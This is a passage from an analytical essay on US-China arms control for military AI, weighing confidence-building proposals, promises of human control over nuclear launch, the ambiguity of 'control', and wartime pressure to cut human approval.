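The *Qiushi* essay instead recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust through practical projects. That might help in an assurance game, where trust matters. But cooperation on flood warnings is weak evidence of how a government would use AI in a war, and it does not reduce the reward for cheating in a prisoner's dilemma. Sisson and Jiang's order seems better because it begins where both countries already have reason to hold back.

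Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals, and it is unclear who would negotiate them. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, while AsiaOne reports that Washington divides AI among several agencies.

### Cheap promises and the pressure of war

One objection is that promises like the Lima sentence might replace more demanding ones. A leader who has affirmed human control can claim to have dealt with the danger, and may then feel less pressure to accept inspections or slow a program. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a related complaint about arms control in general, arguing that Washington often avoids confronting violations to protect the process.

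There is little evidence that this has happened with AI. No government seems to have dropped a demanding measure because it had the Lima sentence instead. The risk would be greater for the prisoner's dilemmas, where a promise without monitoring would leave the incentive to cheat in place but lead the public to think the two countries had reached a deal.

Another problem is that "control" is ambiguous. In March 2026 a spokesman for China's defense ministry said that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control" while criticizing reported American uses of AI against Venezuela and Iran, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Washington could answer that people had approved those operations. Jiang wants a shared definition so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The ambiguity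 did little harm for nuclear launch because neither country wanted much autonomy there. In cyber operations, each country could keep the promise as it understood it and still accuse the other of a violation.

Competition also rewards speed. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe how armed forces could reluctantly remove people from decisions because they fear a faster opponent. The same fear can lead them to shorten testing. At the time, Horowitz and Scharre thought most military use of AI still looked like routine adoption of a new technology. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran.

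Horowitz and Scharre also note that restraint has often collapsed in wartime, even when both sides wanted it. A rule requiring human approval for cyberattacks would probably be hardest to keep in the first hours of a war, when a country might lose ships or aircraft with each delay. The Lima principle is less exposed to that pressure, as long as both countries have nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and don't have to be launched immediately.
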